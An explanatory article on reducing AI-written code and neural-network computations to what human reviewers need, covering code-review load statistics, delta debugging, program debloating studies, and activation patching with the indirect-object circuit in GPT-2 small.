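# Reducing AI-generated code and model computations to what a human reviewer needs to see

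## Why review needs reduction, and what a reduction is

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. On GitHub and similar platforms, the change arrives as a pull request, a bundle of edits with a description, and the reviewer comments on it, sends it back or approves it. Reviewers read to find defects and to learn what the system now does. AI coding agents can write a whole pull request from a short instruction, and they have strained code review by producing code faster than people can read it.

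Researchers who study trained neural networks have a harder version of the same problem. A large network's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and the arithmetic that combines them, and people couldn't read these the way they read code, no matter how many reviewers they had.

People in both fields often work with a reduction, which is a smaller program, subgraph or description that stands in for the whole with respect to one chosen behaviour. Software engineers developed methods for this over decades, mostly for debugging. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, have arrived at fairly similar methods. They delete parts and test what is left, trace which parts feed into which, or rewrite the computation in a simpler form.

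### The review load

AI companies publish figures for how much of their own code AI writes. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told the US securities regulator its Claude models wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with the code subject to engineers' approval.

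These numbers are self-reported. Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution", according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), so it could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. The company also acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Even if much of the extra volume is test code and throwaway scripts, reviewers do not read 45 times faster than they did in 2024.

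*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect on reviewers using detailed records from one mid-sized business-software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate the tools' own effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their preferred estimate of the increase associated with AI use is a factor of 1.46. This is smaller than the overall rise because it excludes changes that affected the whole company in a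 given month.

The company-wide totals matter more for review. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume while the number of people reviewing rose to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The changes also got longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. The company coped mostly by moving review to machines:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
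| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

These review figures are a plain time series, separate from the before-and-after comparison, so they show what happened at the firm but don't establish why. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed about flat. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since reverts miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. They also treat the firm's gains as an upper bound, because they consider it an unusually favourable site, with no cap on tool spending and many new repositories. A Harvard study of more than 700 firms by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, reported by Ars Technica and in UA.News' *AI zwiększyła ilość kodu, lecz nie wydań oprogramowania*, found smaller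 changes in the same direction: after firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 23%, the average time to merge one by 49%, and the share of staff who take part in review by 14%.

The evidence from public projects is less clear. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. It found no recorded review for 61% of them. Another 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, leaving about 16% with visible human participation.

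The 61% may include many changes that someone did review. Duma and colleagues count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer inspects and merges it without leaving a trace, because they cannot distinguish this from a blind merge in their data. Such unrecorded review could be common, since about half of all pull requests at He and colleagues' company got a human approval without comment. The figure also depends on the mix of repositories. In repositories where Duma and colleagues could also sample human-written pull requests, the unreviewed share was 29% for agents' changes and 35% for people's. Humans visibly took part in 30.1% of the ag pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones, but they took part differently. About a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

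The neglect may also have been temporary. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a different sample of public projects and found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. They warn that defensible choices of method can reverse such findings. In their sample, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes. Whether the rate of independent review for agents' work is above or below the human rate depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. The evidence that there is more to review is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people have stopped reviewing.

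Reviewers report strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from others there. Of those asked, 56% said that keeping up with the volume and pace of review had become harder since AI-assisted writing arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. Some 47% said they now fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often, while 19% said this happened less often. Reviewers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to use it.

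The most common use of AI among these reviewers, named by 79% of those asked, was to understand a pull request and guide their own reading of it. This is already an informal reduction, because the reviewer reads a summary or walkthrough in place of some of the code. But a summary usually doesn't specify which behaviour and inputs it covers, or how to check it against the code.

### Three choices

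A small function is enough to show why those details matter. It computes what a customer pays for an order.

```
 1  def total(price, qty, country, coupon):
 2      net = price * qty
 3      log_order(price, qty)
 4      if coupon == "SAVE10":
 5          net = net * 0.9
 6      if qty > 100:
 7          net = net * 0.8
 8      tax = 0.2 if country == "UK" else 0
 9      banner = "Thanks!"
10      show(banner)
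11      return net * (1 + tax)
```

One execution of the program is `total(50, 2, "UK", None)`, an order for two items at 50 each from a British customer with no coupon. Line 2 sets `net` to 100. The conditions on lines 4 and 6 are false, so lines 5 and 7 never run. Line 8 sets `tax` to 0.2, and line 11 returns 100 × 1.2 = 120. The program also logs the order and shows a banner, but neither affects the result.

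Reducing this function requires choosing a behaviour (the output or property under review), an input domain (the inputs for which the reduction should hold) and a test of sameness (the rule for when the reduction's output counts as matching the original's). Which lines remain depends on these choices. The table assumes that the logging and banner calls work without errors and have no other effects.

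| Behaviour | Input domain | Test of sameness | Lines that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return value | The one observed run | Exact equality | 1, 2, 8, 11 |
| Return value | Every order | Exact equality | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 |
| Return value | Every order | Within 15% | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 11 |
| Text on screen | Every order | Exact equality | 1, 9, 10 |

Lines 4 and 5 can be removed under the 15% test because leaving out the 10% discount makes the price only about 11% too high. Lines 6 and 7 stay because leaving out the bulk discount would make it 25% too high.

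The four-line version in the top row returns the correct result for the observed run but not for some other inputs. With the coupon, the original returns 108 and the reduction still returns 120. For 200 items at 1 each and no coupon, the original returns 192 and the reduction returns 240. The four lines are correct for every order of at most 100 items without the coupon, but the single run doesn't establish that. If the method allows rewriting as well as deletion, an even shorter program that ignores its inputs and returns 120 passes the same test, but it explains nothing about how the original computed that result.

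In symbols, let *f* be the whole program or network, *r* the reduction and *D* the input domain. Let *b* pick out the behaviour, let *d* measure the distance between two outputs, and let ε be the largest distance that still counts as the same. The claim is then

*d*(*b*(*f*(*x*)), *b*(*r*(*x*))) ≤ ε for every *x* in *D*.

Exact equality is the case ε = 0. Work on networks often relies on the weaker claim that the distance is small on average over *D*. The average can be small even when the distance is large on a few inputs, and those may be the inputs that matter to a reviewer. A reduction's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the whole. Measuring faithfulness requires fixing all three choices, so two people who choose differently can report different figures for the same reduction and both be correct.

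### Static and dynamic analysis

There are two broad ways to find which parts of a program affect a behaviour. In static analysis, a person or tool reasons from the program's text about all possible executions, without running it. In dynamic analysis, someone runs the program and works from a trace, the record of that run.

On `total`, a static analysis of the return value keeps lines 5 and 7, since some caller might pass the coupon or order 101 items. A dynamic analysis of the observed run leaves them out, since they did not run. Neither is mistaken. The static result covers tomorrow's orders as well as today's, and the cost is that it keeps more. The dynamic result is shorter and says nothing directly about any other order. (A slice, which keeps the statements that can affect a chosen value, comes in a static and a dynamic version for this reason.)

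The number of unneeded lines that static tools keep grows quickly in real programs. Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program and every line, whether that line will ever run. A static tool designed to miss nothing therefore has to keep every line it cannot rule out. Suppose the shop's website always passes `None` for the coupon. A tool that looks only at `total` cannot detect this, so it keeps lines 4 and 5, and a reviewer has to read code for a discount that no customer gets.

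Dynamic analysis can also hide a fault from the reviewer, which is worse for review. Suppose the author had typed 0.09 instead of 0.9 on line 5, so that customers with a coupon pay a tenth of what they should. A reduction from the observed run omits line 5. The reduction is correct for that run, but a reviewer who reads only the reduction cannot see the fault.

### Sufficient, necessary, minimal

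A set of parts is sufficient for a behaviour if those parts alone reproduce it under the chosen test. Lines 1, 2, 8 and 11 are sufficient for the 120. The entire function is also sufficient, so sufficiency alone is easy to achieve. A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. Line 3 is not necessary, but line 2 is, because without it `net` has no value when the program reaches line 11.

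A reduction is minimal if removing anything more would lose the behaviour. The four lines are minimal when only whole lines can be deleted. A method that could also rewrite part of a line would shorten line 8 to `tax = 0.2`, so whether a reduction is minimal depends on the edits the method can make.

Redundancy makes it harder to identify which lines are necessary. Suppose line 8 appeared twice. Deleting either copy alone would change nothing, but deleting both would break the function, so someone who tested the lines one at a time would conclude that neither was necessary. There would be two minimal reductions, each keeping one copy, and nothing about the program would make either the right one. The same problem can easily arise in networks, because several components can contribute to the same output.

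Checking minimality in full also takes a lot of computation. The ten lines under the header have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and each extra line doubles the number. Practical methods mostly provide a weaker guarantee, such as that no single remaining part can be removed.

### A transformer as a graph

To apply these ideas to a language model, we need to know its parts. Nearly all current language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is weak by today's standards, but it has the usual layout and few enough parts to count.

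The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small) for each token and adds information about the token's position. Each layer in turn then updates the vector at every token position, which is called the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP.

An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix,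 and adds the result to the stream. A component's activations are the numbers it produces during one run.

If *x* stands for the residual streams at all positions when they enter a layer, the layer computes

*y* = *x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*), and then *z* = *y* + *m*(*y*),

where the *h*'s are the heads and *m* is the MLP. (The formulas omit a rescaling step that comes before each component.) After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The model converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. It follows that for any two tokens *a* and *b*,

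log(*p*ₐ / *p*_b) = logit(*a*) − logit(*b*).

This is why researchers often choose a logit difference as the behaviour to study. It measures how strongly the model prefers one next word over another, and the rest of the vocabulary cancels out.

The additions in the layer formula also allow the model to be viewed as a graph. Every component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of the initial vectors and all earlier outputs, and one can treat each term as a separate connection from an earlier component to a later one. GPT-2 small then becomes a graph of 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output. It has 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if one counts separately the three ways a head uses its input (two to set the weights and one to supply what it averages). A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces a behaviour when the rest of the graph is disabled. The number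 of subsets of the 156 heads and MLPs has 47 digits, so finding the best circuit by trying them all is infeasible.

This graph differs from the program in two ways that matter for everything researchers do with it. In `total`, lines 5 and 7 did not run, so the trace alone was enough to rule them out. In a standard transformer, every head and every MLP computes something on every prompt, so a record of what ran can't be used to rule any of them out, and researchers have to measure how much each component contributed. (Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their MLPs, are a partial exception.)

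Removing a head is also less clean than deleting line 3, because later components still require a value where the head's output used to be. The researcher has to supply zero, the head's average output, or its output on some other prompt. Researchers call this ablation, and the choice of substitute can change which components appear to matter.

The effects then come in degrees. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", the behaviour is the preference for "Paris" over "Rome", and the full model gives a logit difference of 4.0 while some small subgraph gives 3.6. "Paris" is then about 55 times as probable as "Rome" in the full model and about 37 times as probable in the subgraph. The subgraph passes if the test is which word scores higher, but fails if the logit difference must be within 5% of the original. Because the input domain contains only this prompt, the result doesn't show whether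 the same subgraph would help the model name the capital of Spain.

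## Deleting code and re-running the tests

A programmer can test whether a behaviour depends on a line of code by deleting the line and running the program again. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this to shorten bug reports and called the method delta debugging. In July 1999 the Mozilla browser project had more than 370 open reports that nobody had yet simplified, according to Zeller's manuscript version, *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. Delta debugging starts from an input that crashes a program and deletes pieces of it for as long as the crash persists. It also works on source code, because a tool can cut a source file into pieces like any other input.

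### The ddmin algorithm

The core algorithm, ddmin, needs a list of units (characters, lines or statements) and an automatic test that checks whether the behaviour remains. Let *c* be the current list and *n* the number of chunks it is split into, starting at 2.

1. Split *c* into *n* chunks of about equal size.
2. Test each chunk on its own. If one still shows the behaviour, it becomes the new *c*. Set *n* to 2 and return to step 1.
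3. Otherwise, test each complement, which is *c* with one chunk taken out. If one still shows the behaviour, it becomes the new *c*. Lower *n* by one, but not below 2, and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, if any chunk holds more than one unit, double *n* (up to the number of units) and return to step 1.
5. Otherwise, stop and return *c*.

Step 2 is quick when the behaviour depends on one small region. Step 3 is slower but works even when the needed parts are far apart. Lowering *n* by only one keeps the chunks the same size, so the tool can reuse earlier test results.

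Suppose the test requires `total(50, 2, "UK", None)`, using the function from the previous section, to return 120. The algorithm keeps the header and treats each `if` and its body as one unit, which leaves eight units. Neither half passes the test alone, because lines 2–7 never return anything and lines 8–11 use `net` before it has a value, so the algorithm tries smaller chunks.

| Units per chunk | Deletion that still returns 120 | Lines left |
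|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 2–11 |
| 2 | 4–7 | 2, 3, 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| 1 | 3 | 2, 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 2, 8, 9, 11 |
| 1 | 9 | 2, 8, 11 |
| 1 | none | 2, 8, 11 |

This requires testing 27 of the 256 possible subsets. Line 9 shows why the algorithm has to retry failed deletions. The first attempt to delete line 9 fails because line 10 displays the banner that line 9 defines. Once the algorithm has deleted line 10, it can delete line 9 too. A tool that made a single pass from top to bottom would have kept line 9.

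Every ddmin result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single unit loses the behaviour. The algorithm stops only after it has tried removing each remaining unit by itself and lost the behaviour each time. But it doesn't check pairs or larger groups, so a smaller reduction may exist.

That happens on `total` if the units are raw lines. Splitting the ten lines evenly into four chunks puts lines 4 and 5 in the same chunk, and the algorithm deletes both at once. Lines 6 and 7 share a chunk with line 8, which has to stay, so that chunk can't be deleted. Later the algorithm tries lines 6 and 7 only one at a time. Deleting line 6 leaves an indented line with no condition above it, and deleting line 7 leaves a condition with no body. Python rejects both, so the algorithm stops at lines 2, 6, 7, 8 and 11, which is 1-minimal but two lines longer than necessary. Ruling this out in general would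 require testing every subset of the result.

For a list of *k* units, Zeller gives a worst case of *k*² + 3*k* tests. Splitting the list down to single units takes up to 4*k* tests if no test along the way reproduces the behaviour. If only the last complement tested in each round then reproduces it, each round removes one unit and takes two tests for every unit that remains, which adds *k*² − *k* tests. In the best case, a single unit triggers the behaviour regardless of which other units are present, so the search is a binary search and needs at most 2 log₂ *k* tests.

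Real inputs fall anywhere between these. Zeller fed random characters to Unix utilities and shrank the inputs that crashed them. For a plotting program, 24 tests cut a million characters to one. For flex, a tool that generates text scanners, 494 tests cut a million characters to 2,122, and removing one more character took over 10,000 more tests. Printing an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and 57 tests reduced the page to one line. Running the algorithm again on that line's characters left only `<SELECT>`, the tag that opens a drop-down menu. The original page had several such tags, any of which might have been enough to cause the crash, and the algorithm kept one.

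### Reducers that know the language

Deleting characters from a program mostly produces text that no longer compiles. Zeller took a 755-character C program that crashed the GCC compiler and reduced it to 77 characters. The first two tests cut it to 188 characters, and the rest of the reduction took 731 more tests, many of them on fragments with broken syntax.

C poses a worse problem, because some programs compile but rely on undefined behaviour, operations for which the language standard prescribes no result. A compiler may do anything with these programs, so they can't show that it has a bug. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, found that plain delta debugging on C typically produced programs that were too large or relied on undefined behaviour. John Regehr recalls in *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* that he had reported around 500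 compiler bugs, and that reducing the test programs had become the bottleneck.

C-Reduce, the tool that came out of this work, uses edits specific to C, such as simplifying expressions, removing declarations and collapsing control flow. According to *C-Reduce and Compiler Test-Case Reduction*, it has cut generated programs of several thousand lines to fewer than ten. Perses, a later reducer, is more general. It parses the program with the language's grammar and tries only edits that keep the program grammatical, so it never tests a program with an incomplete `if`. This avoids the problem with lines 6 and 7, though a grammatical program can still use a variable that was never set.

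Language models can also suggest edits that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as merging a small function into its caller. The reducer runs the usual test on each suggestion and discards the ones that fail. A bad suggestion therefore wastes time and may break behaviour the test doesn't cover, but it cannot break the tested behaviour.

### The test decides the result

Suppose a reducer may rewrite expressions as well as delete lines, and the test is still that the one order returns 120. Starting from lines 2, 8 and 11, it can shorten line 8 to `tax = 0.2`, replace `price * qty` with 100, fold both values into the last line, and end at the program from the previous section that ignores its inputs:

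```
def total(price, qty, country, coupon):
    return 120
```

Every step passes the test. This result would be fine for a compiler bug, because the person reading the reduced program is investigating the compiler and doesn't care what the program was for. A code reviewer needs to understand the program itself, so a reducer for reviewers should only delete code, or else run a much stronger test. Adding one more order to the test helps only a little. Requiring that 200 items at 1 each return 192 rules out the constant, but a reducer that rewrites code can still produce a program that returns 192 when `qty` exceeds 100 and 120 otherwise.

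Regehr makes the same complaint about his own tool, which tends to give users what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Frama-C (2013), a project that develops static analysis tools for C, warns that writing the acceptance test has subtle pitfalls, and that these are more troublesome when debugging a static analyser than when debugging a compiler.

In the experiments with random characters, Zeller's original test accepted any crash, so a reduced input could trigger a different fault from the one he started with. He repeated the runs with a stricter test that also required the same chain of function calls at the moment of the crash. The reduced input for flex grew from 2,121 characters to 6,749, while the reduced inputs for three of the other five programs stayed the same size. If the test compares the program's complete behaviour, nearly all of the input becomes necessary and little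 can be removed.

### Debloating whole applications

Debloating tries to delete unneeded code from finished applications. For a user who only compresses files with `bzip2`, a debloater tries to produce a version without the decompression code. The usual aims are to give attackers less code to exploit and to save space. Debloating is relevant to reviewers because debloaters try to do to programs of realistic size what ddmin did to ten lines, and because researchers have checked the results.

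The tools differ in how the user states what to keep, according to *Sok*, a survey of the field (Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani, 2024). Chisel and Razor take test cases. Chisel edits source code by delta debugging, and a learned model guides which deletions it tries. It accepts a deletion when the remaining program compiles and passes the tests. Razor works on the compiled program. It records which instructions the tests execute and builds a new version around them.

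Static specialisers such as TRIMMER, OCCAM and LMCAS take a configuration instead, typically the command line the user will start the program with. They translate the source into the compiler's internal form, replace the configured settings with constants, and let the compiler's optimisations delete code that can no longer run. If the shop's website always passes `None` for the coupon, a specialiser given this fact can replace the condition on line 4 with `False` and delete lines 4 and 5. It keeps lines 6 and 7 because `qty` could still have any value. The deletion is as reliable as the compiler's analysis and doesn't depend on a test suite, but the user has to commit to one configuration in advance.

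Repeated deletion is also slow at this scale, because each attempt requires compiling the program and running all the tests. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chisel used an average of 282 minutes of processor time on simple programs and 2,241 minutes on medium ones. Excluding one outlying program, every tool outside the Chisel family averaged 25 minutes or less.

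### How often debloated programs still work

Brown and colleagues ran ten debloating tools on 20 C and C++ programs: ten simple utilities, six programs of medium complexity and four of high complexity, such as the web server nginx. They first tested whether each debloated program could still perform the functions it was meant to keep. On the medium- and high-complexity programs, only 22% of attempts produced a program that passed. Only two tools succeeded on all ten simple utilities, which earlier papers had used heavily.

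They then compared each of the 90 debloated programs that had passed with its original for up to 12 hours, using sample inputs and automatically generated variations of them. The outputs should match for kept features but not for removed ones. The comparison found errors or crashes in 25 of the 90 programs. In 39 of the other 65, features marked for removal still worked. That left 26 programs, or 13% of all 200 attempts, which is the study's headline figure.

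The 13% therefore mixes two kinds of failure, and for review they are far apart. A reduction that keeps too much wastes the reader's time, while one that has lost part of the behaviour misleads. Counting only errors and crashes, 65 of the 200 attempts, or about a third, came through. On the other hand, 20 of the 26 full successes came from tools that only remove library functions the program can never call, which is an easier job. Just six attempts to remove a program's own features passed everything. (Brown and colleagues put this at 3.3% of 180 attempts. Eight such tools on 20 programs would make 160 attempts, or 3.75%.)

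These tests can show that a debloated program is wrong, but not which code it should have contained. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) built an answer key for 11 programs. They chose one function to keep in each program, and two people independently reduced the source by hand to the code for that function and its error handling. The two agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

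Bilal and colleagues then scored each tool on the share of needed code it removed and the share of unneeded code it kept. They counted lines for the tools that edit source code, but whole functions for the specialisers, which rearrange the code too much for a line-by-line comparison.

| Tool | How it selects code | Counted in | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | deletion and tests | lines | 71% | 9% |
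| Chisel | deletion and tests | lines | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | execution during tests | lines | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | the same, plus static analysis | lines | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | static analysis | functions | 5% | 85% |
| TRIMMER | static analysis | functions | 6% | 66% |
| OCCAM | static analysis | functions | 0% | 80% |

The figures are averages over the programs each tool could process. The study found that dynamic tools remove up to 94% of the lines that should stay. That maximum comes from Blade on the text editor `sed`, which is an extreme case. The chosen function was to run an arbitrary editing script, which may use any feature, so the hand-made version keeps 92% of the source. A handful of test scripts exercises a small part of that code, and Blade deleted nearly all the rest. On average, Blade and Chisel still each remove more than 70% of the needed lines.

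The specialisers make the opposite mistake and keep too much code. In several programs, LMCAS kept every function that the answer key leaves out. Counting by function probably makes the specialisers look somewhat worse than they are, because a function counts as kept even if the tool has removed most of its code. But Bilal and colleagues examined the wrongly kept functions and found that they tended to be large and held most of the dead code.

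Deletions that pass the tests can remove code a reviewer needs to see. Blade, Chisel and Razor removed the code in `uniq` that stops the program when a user gives too many file names, and the debloated version can then loop forever. Blade removed the locks that keep parallel threads in `sort` from corrupting a shared queue, because no threads collided during the tests. It also merged the two branches of an `if` in `rm` into one path that runs both. Deleting lines 5 and 6 of `total` would similarly put line 7 under the condition on line 4, so customers with a coupon would get the bulk discount, but the test order would still return 120.

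In another case, Blade deleted the check that stops `rm` from following the directory entries `.` (the current directory) and `..` (the one above it). When Blade then ran the tests, as the method requires, the broken `rm` deleted the system's `/bin` directory and crashed the debloater.

Better test suites would prevent some of this. In *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how Chisel reduced `mkdir` using a test that created `foo/bar`. The result failed on `foo/bar/baz` because Chisel had deleted the loop over directory names. Adding a test for the longer path would have kept the loop. But `mkdir` also has code that reports an error when the operating system fails to create a directory, and no ordinary input triggers it. Bilal and colleagues argue that tests would have to simulate full disks and hardware faults to protect such code, and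 that no existing debloating suite does. Reviewers have particular reason to read error handling, since it seldom runs and its faults can stay hidden for a long time.

### Keeping code that the tests did not reach

Some test-driven tools try to guess what the tests missed. Razor starts from the instructions that ran and uses fixed rules to add nearby paths that look related. If execution still reaches code that Razor has removed, the program aborts, which is safer than continuing without an error check. CovA, which builds on Cov, scores whole functions by how likely they are to belong to the tested features and keeps those with high scores intact. It removes roughly half as much needed code as Cov but keeps more than twice as much unneeded code. Like Razor's, its guesses start from what the tests executed, so a gap in the tests can also lead to gaps in the guesses.

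Lin and colleagues' debloater, LEADER, uses a language model to write more tests. It gives the model the program's manual and the user's tests. The model lists the documented features, picks out those that the user's tests exercise, and writes further tests for them. A coverage tool then marks the lines that no test reaches, and a static analyser flags dangers that deleting them would create, such as a variable that never receives a value. The model uses both results to rewrite each function, with up to three attempts if the new code fails to compile or fails a test.

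To evaluate this, Lin and colleagues gave each tool about a tenth of a program's tests and held back the rest. The results for ten common utilities were:

| Tool | Held-back tests passed |
|---|---|
| LEADER | 96% |
| CovA | 73% |
| Razor | 69% |
| Chisel | 55% |

LEADER removed 54% of the statements, and Chisel removed 71%. The gain in correctness comes almost entirely from the extra tests. LEADER passed only 63% without them, but still scored 97% when every marked line was deleted instead of letting the model decide. The held-back tests exercise the same features as the tests the tools saw, and most check ordinary use, so the 96% score is little evidence of how the reduced programs handle failing disks or colliding threads. The size of LEADER's advantage also depends on the programs. On a second set of 15, Razor did much better than on the first, scoring 88% against LEADER's 95%.

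One small function from the `date` utility shows a risk in letting a model tidy up. The original takes 21 statements to check whether a character is one of six kinds of white space. The tests contained no tabs, so the older tools deleted the line that sets the answer for a tab, and the function then returned whatever value happened to be in memory. A static analyser can catch that. With its extra tests, LEADER produced a correct single line that checks all six characters. Without them, it produced this:

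```
return (c == 32 || c == 10) ? 1 : 0;
```

The code is clean and recognises only the space and the line break. It has no unset variable for an analyser to flag, and a reviewer cannot tell from the code alone that four cases are missing.

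## Removing parts of a network and measuring the output

Researchers can test a component of a neural network by overwriting its activation during a run and measuring how much the output changes, much as a programmer might delete a line of code to see its effect. Much of what they know about doing this carefully comes from one small task, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small gives "Mary", the indirect object of the unfinished clause, a higher probability as the next word than "John", the subject. Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

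### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. It takes three runs, shown here with made-up numbers:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt above. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3.5.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads a similar prompt that calls for a different answer: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The difference, still Mary minus John, is now −3.5. The researcher stores every component's activations.
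3. **Patched run.** The model reads the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one attention head's output with its stored value. Everything after that head is computed afresh. If the difference falls to 2.1, the patch has covered 1.4 of the 7.0 that separate the first two runs, or 20%.

Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads shows roughly where the model handles the task. The result depends on the corrupted prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts here call for a name, so a head that only makes names more likely than other words produces much the same activation in both, and patching it changes little. Finding that head requires a corrupted prompt that no name would complete.

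The procedure above is called noising because it puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test which ones break the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test which ones restore it. The two methods can identify different components in the same network. Suppose a component C works only if it gets the right input from both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. If C can work from either A or B, denoising identifies both, but noising A alone has no effect because B still supplies what C needs. The duplicated tax line from the first section was an example of this second case.

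Denoising can also make an early component seem irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", since that activation already includes the head's effect. Restoring the head's output alone doesn't help if "Peace" is still corrupted. So researchers may restore the model's output by denoising one stage of a circuit and miss the stages before it.

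### Zero, mean or another prompt's value

Zero is the simplest of the three usual substitutes for an ablated activation. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts while keeping what they share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as one where Alice and Bob go to the store and Charlie gives a drink. These sentences have no right answer, so the average contains no information about which name to choose. They averaged only over sentences from the same template so that each position kept its grammatical role.

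Resampling ablation replaces the component's value with its value on one other prompt, which is the same operation as noising. The replacement is a value the network produces, whereas an average may be unlike anything later components normally receive. However, the result depends on which other prompt the researcher picks.

No single replacement for removed activations works best in every case. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested a search method on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The method recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from other inputs, which is called resampling. The researchers still prefer resampling for language models.

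### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit from the output backwards. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to chosen others and leaves its remaining connections alone. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. They found 26 heads, which carry out roughly this procedure:

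- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads put most of their attention on the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
- At the last word, four heads pick up this record and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
- Three name-mover heads, also at the last word, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Some of the other heads detect the repeated name in a different way, and two make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two limit the model's confidence so that its penalty is smaller when it is wrong.

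Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running alongside the 26 heads. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit is therefore a reduction of the attention heads and describes little of the rest of the network.

The circuit did point to a fault in the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice before the answer. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without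 knowing the circuit.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the right name to the output. They labelled the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, and another had seemed to copy the subject of the clause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup behavior comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

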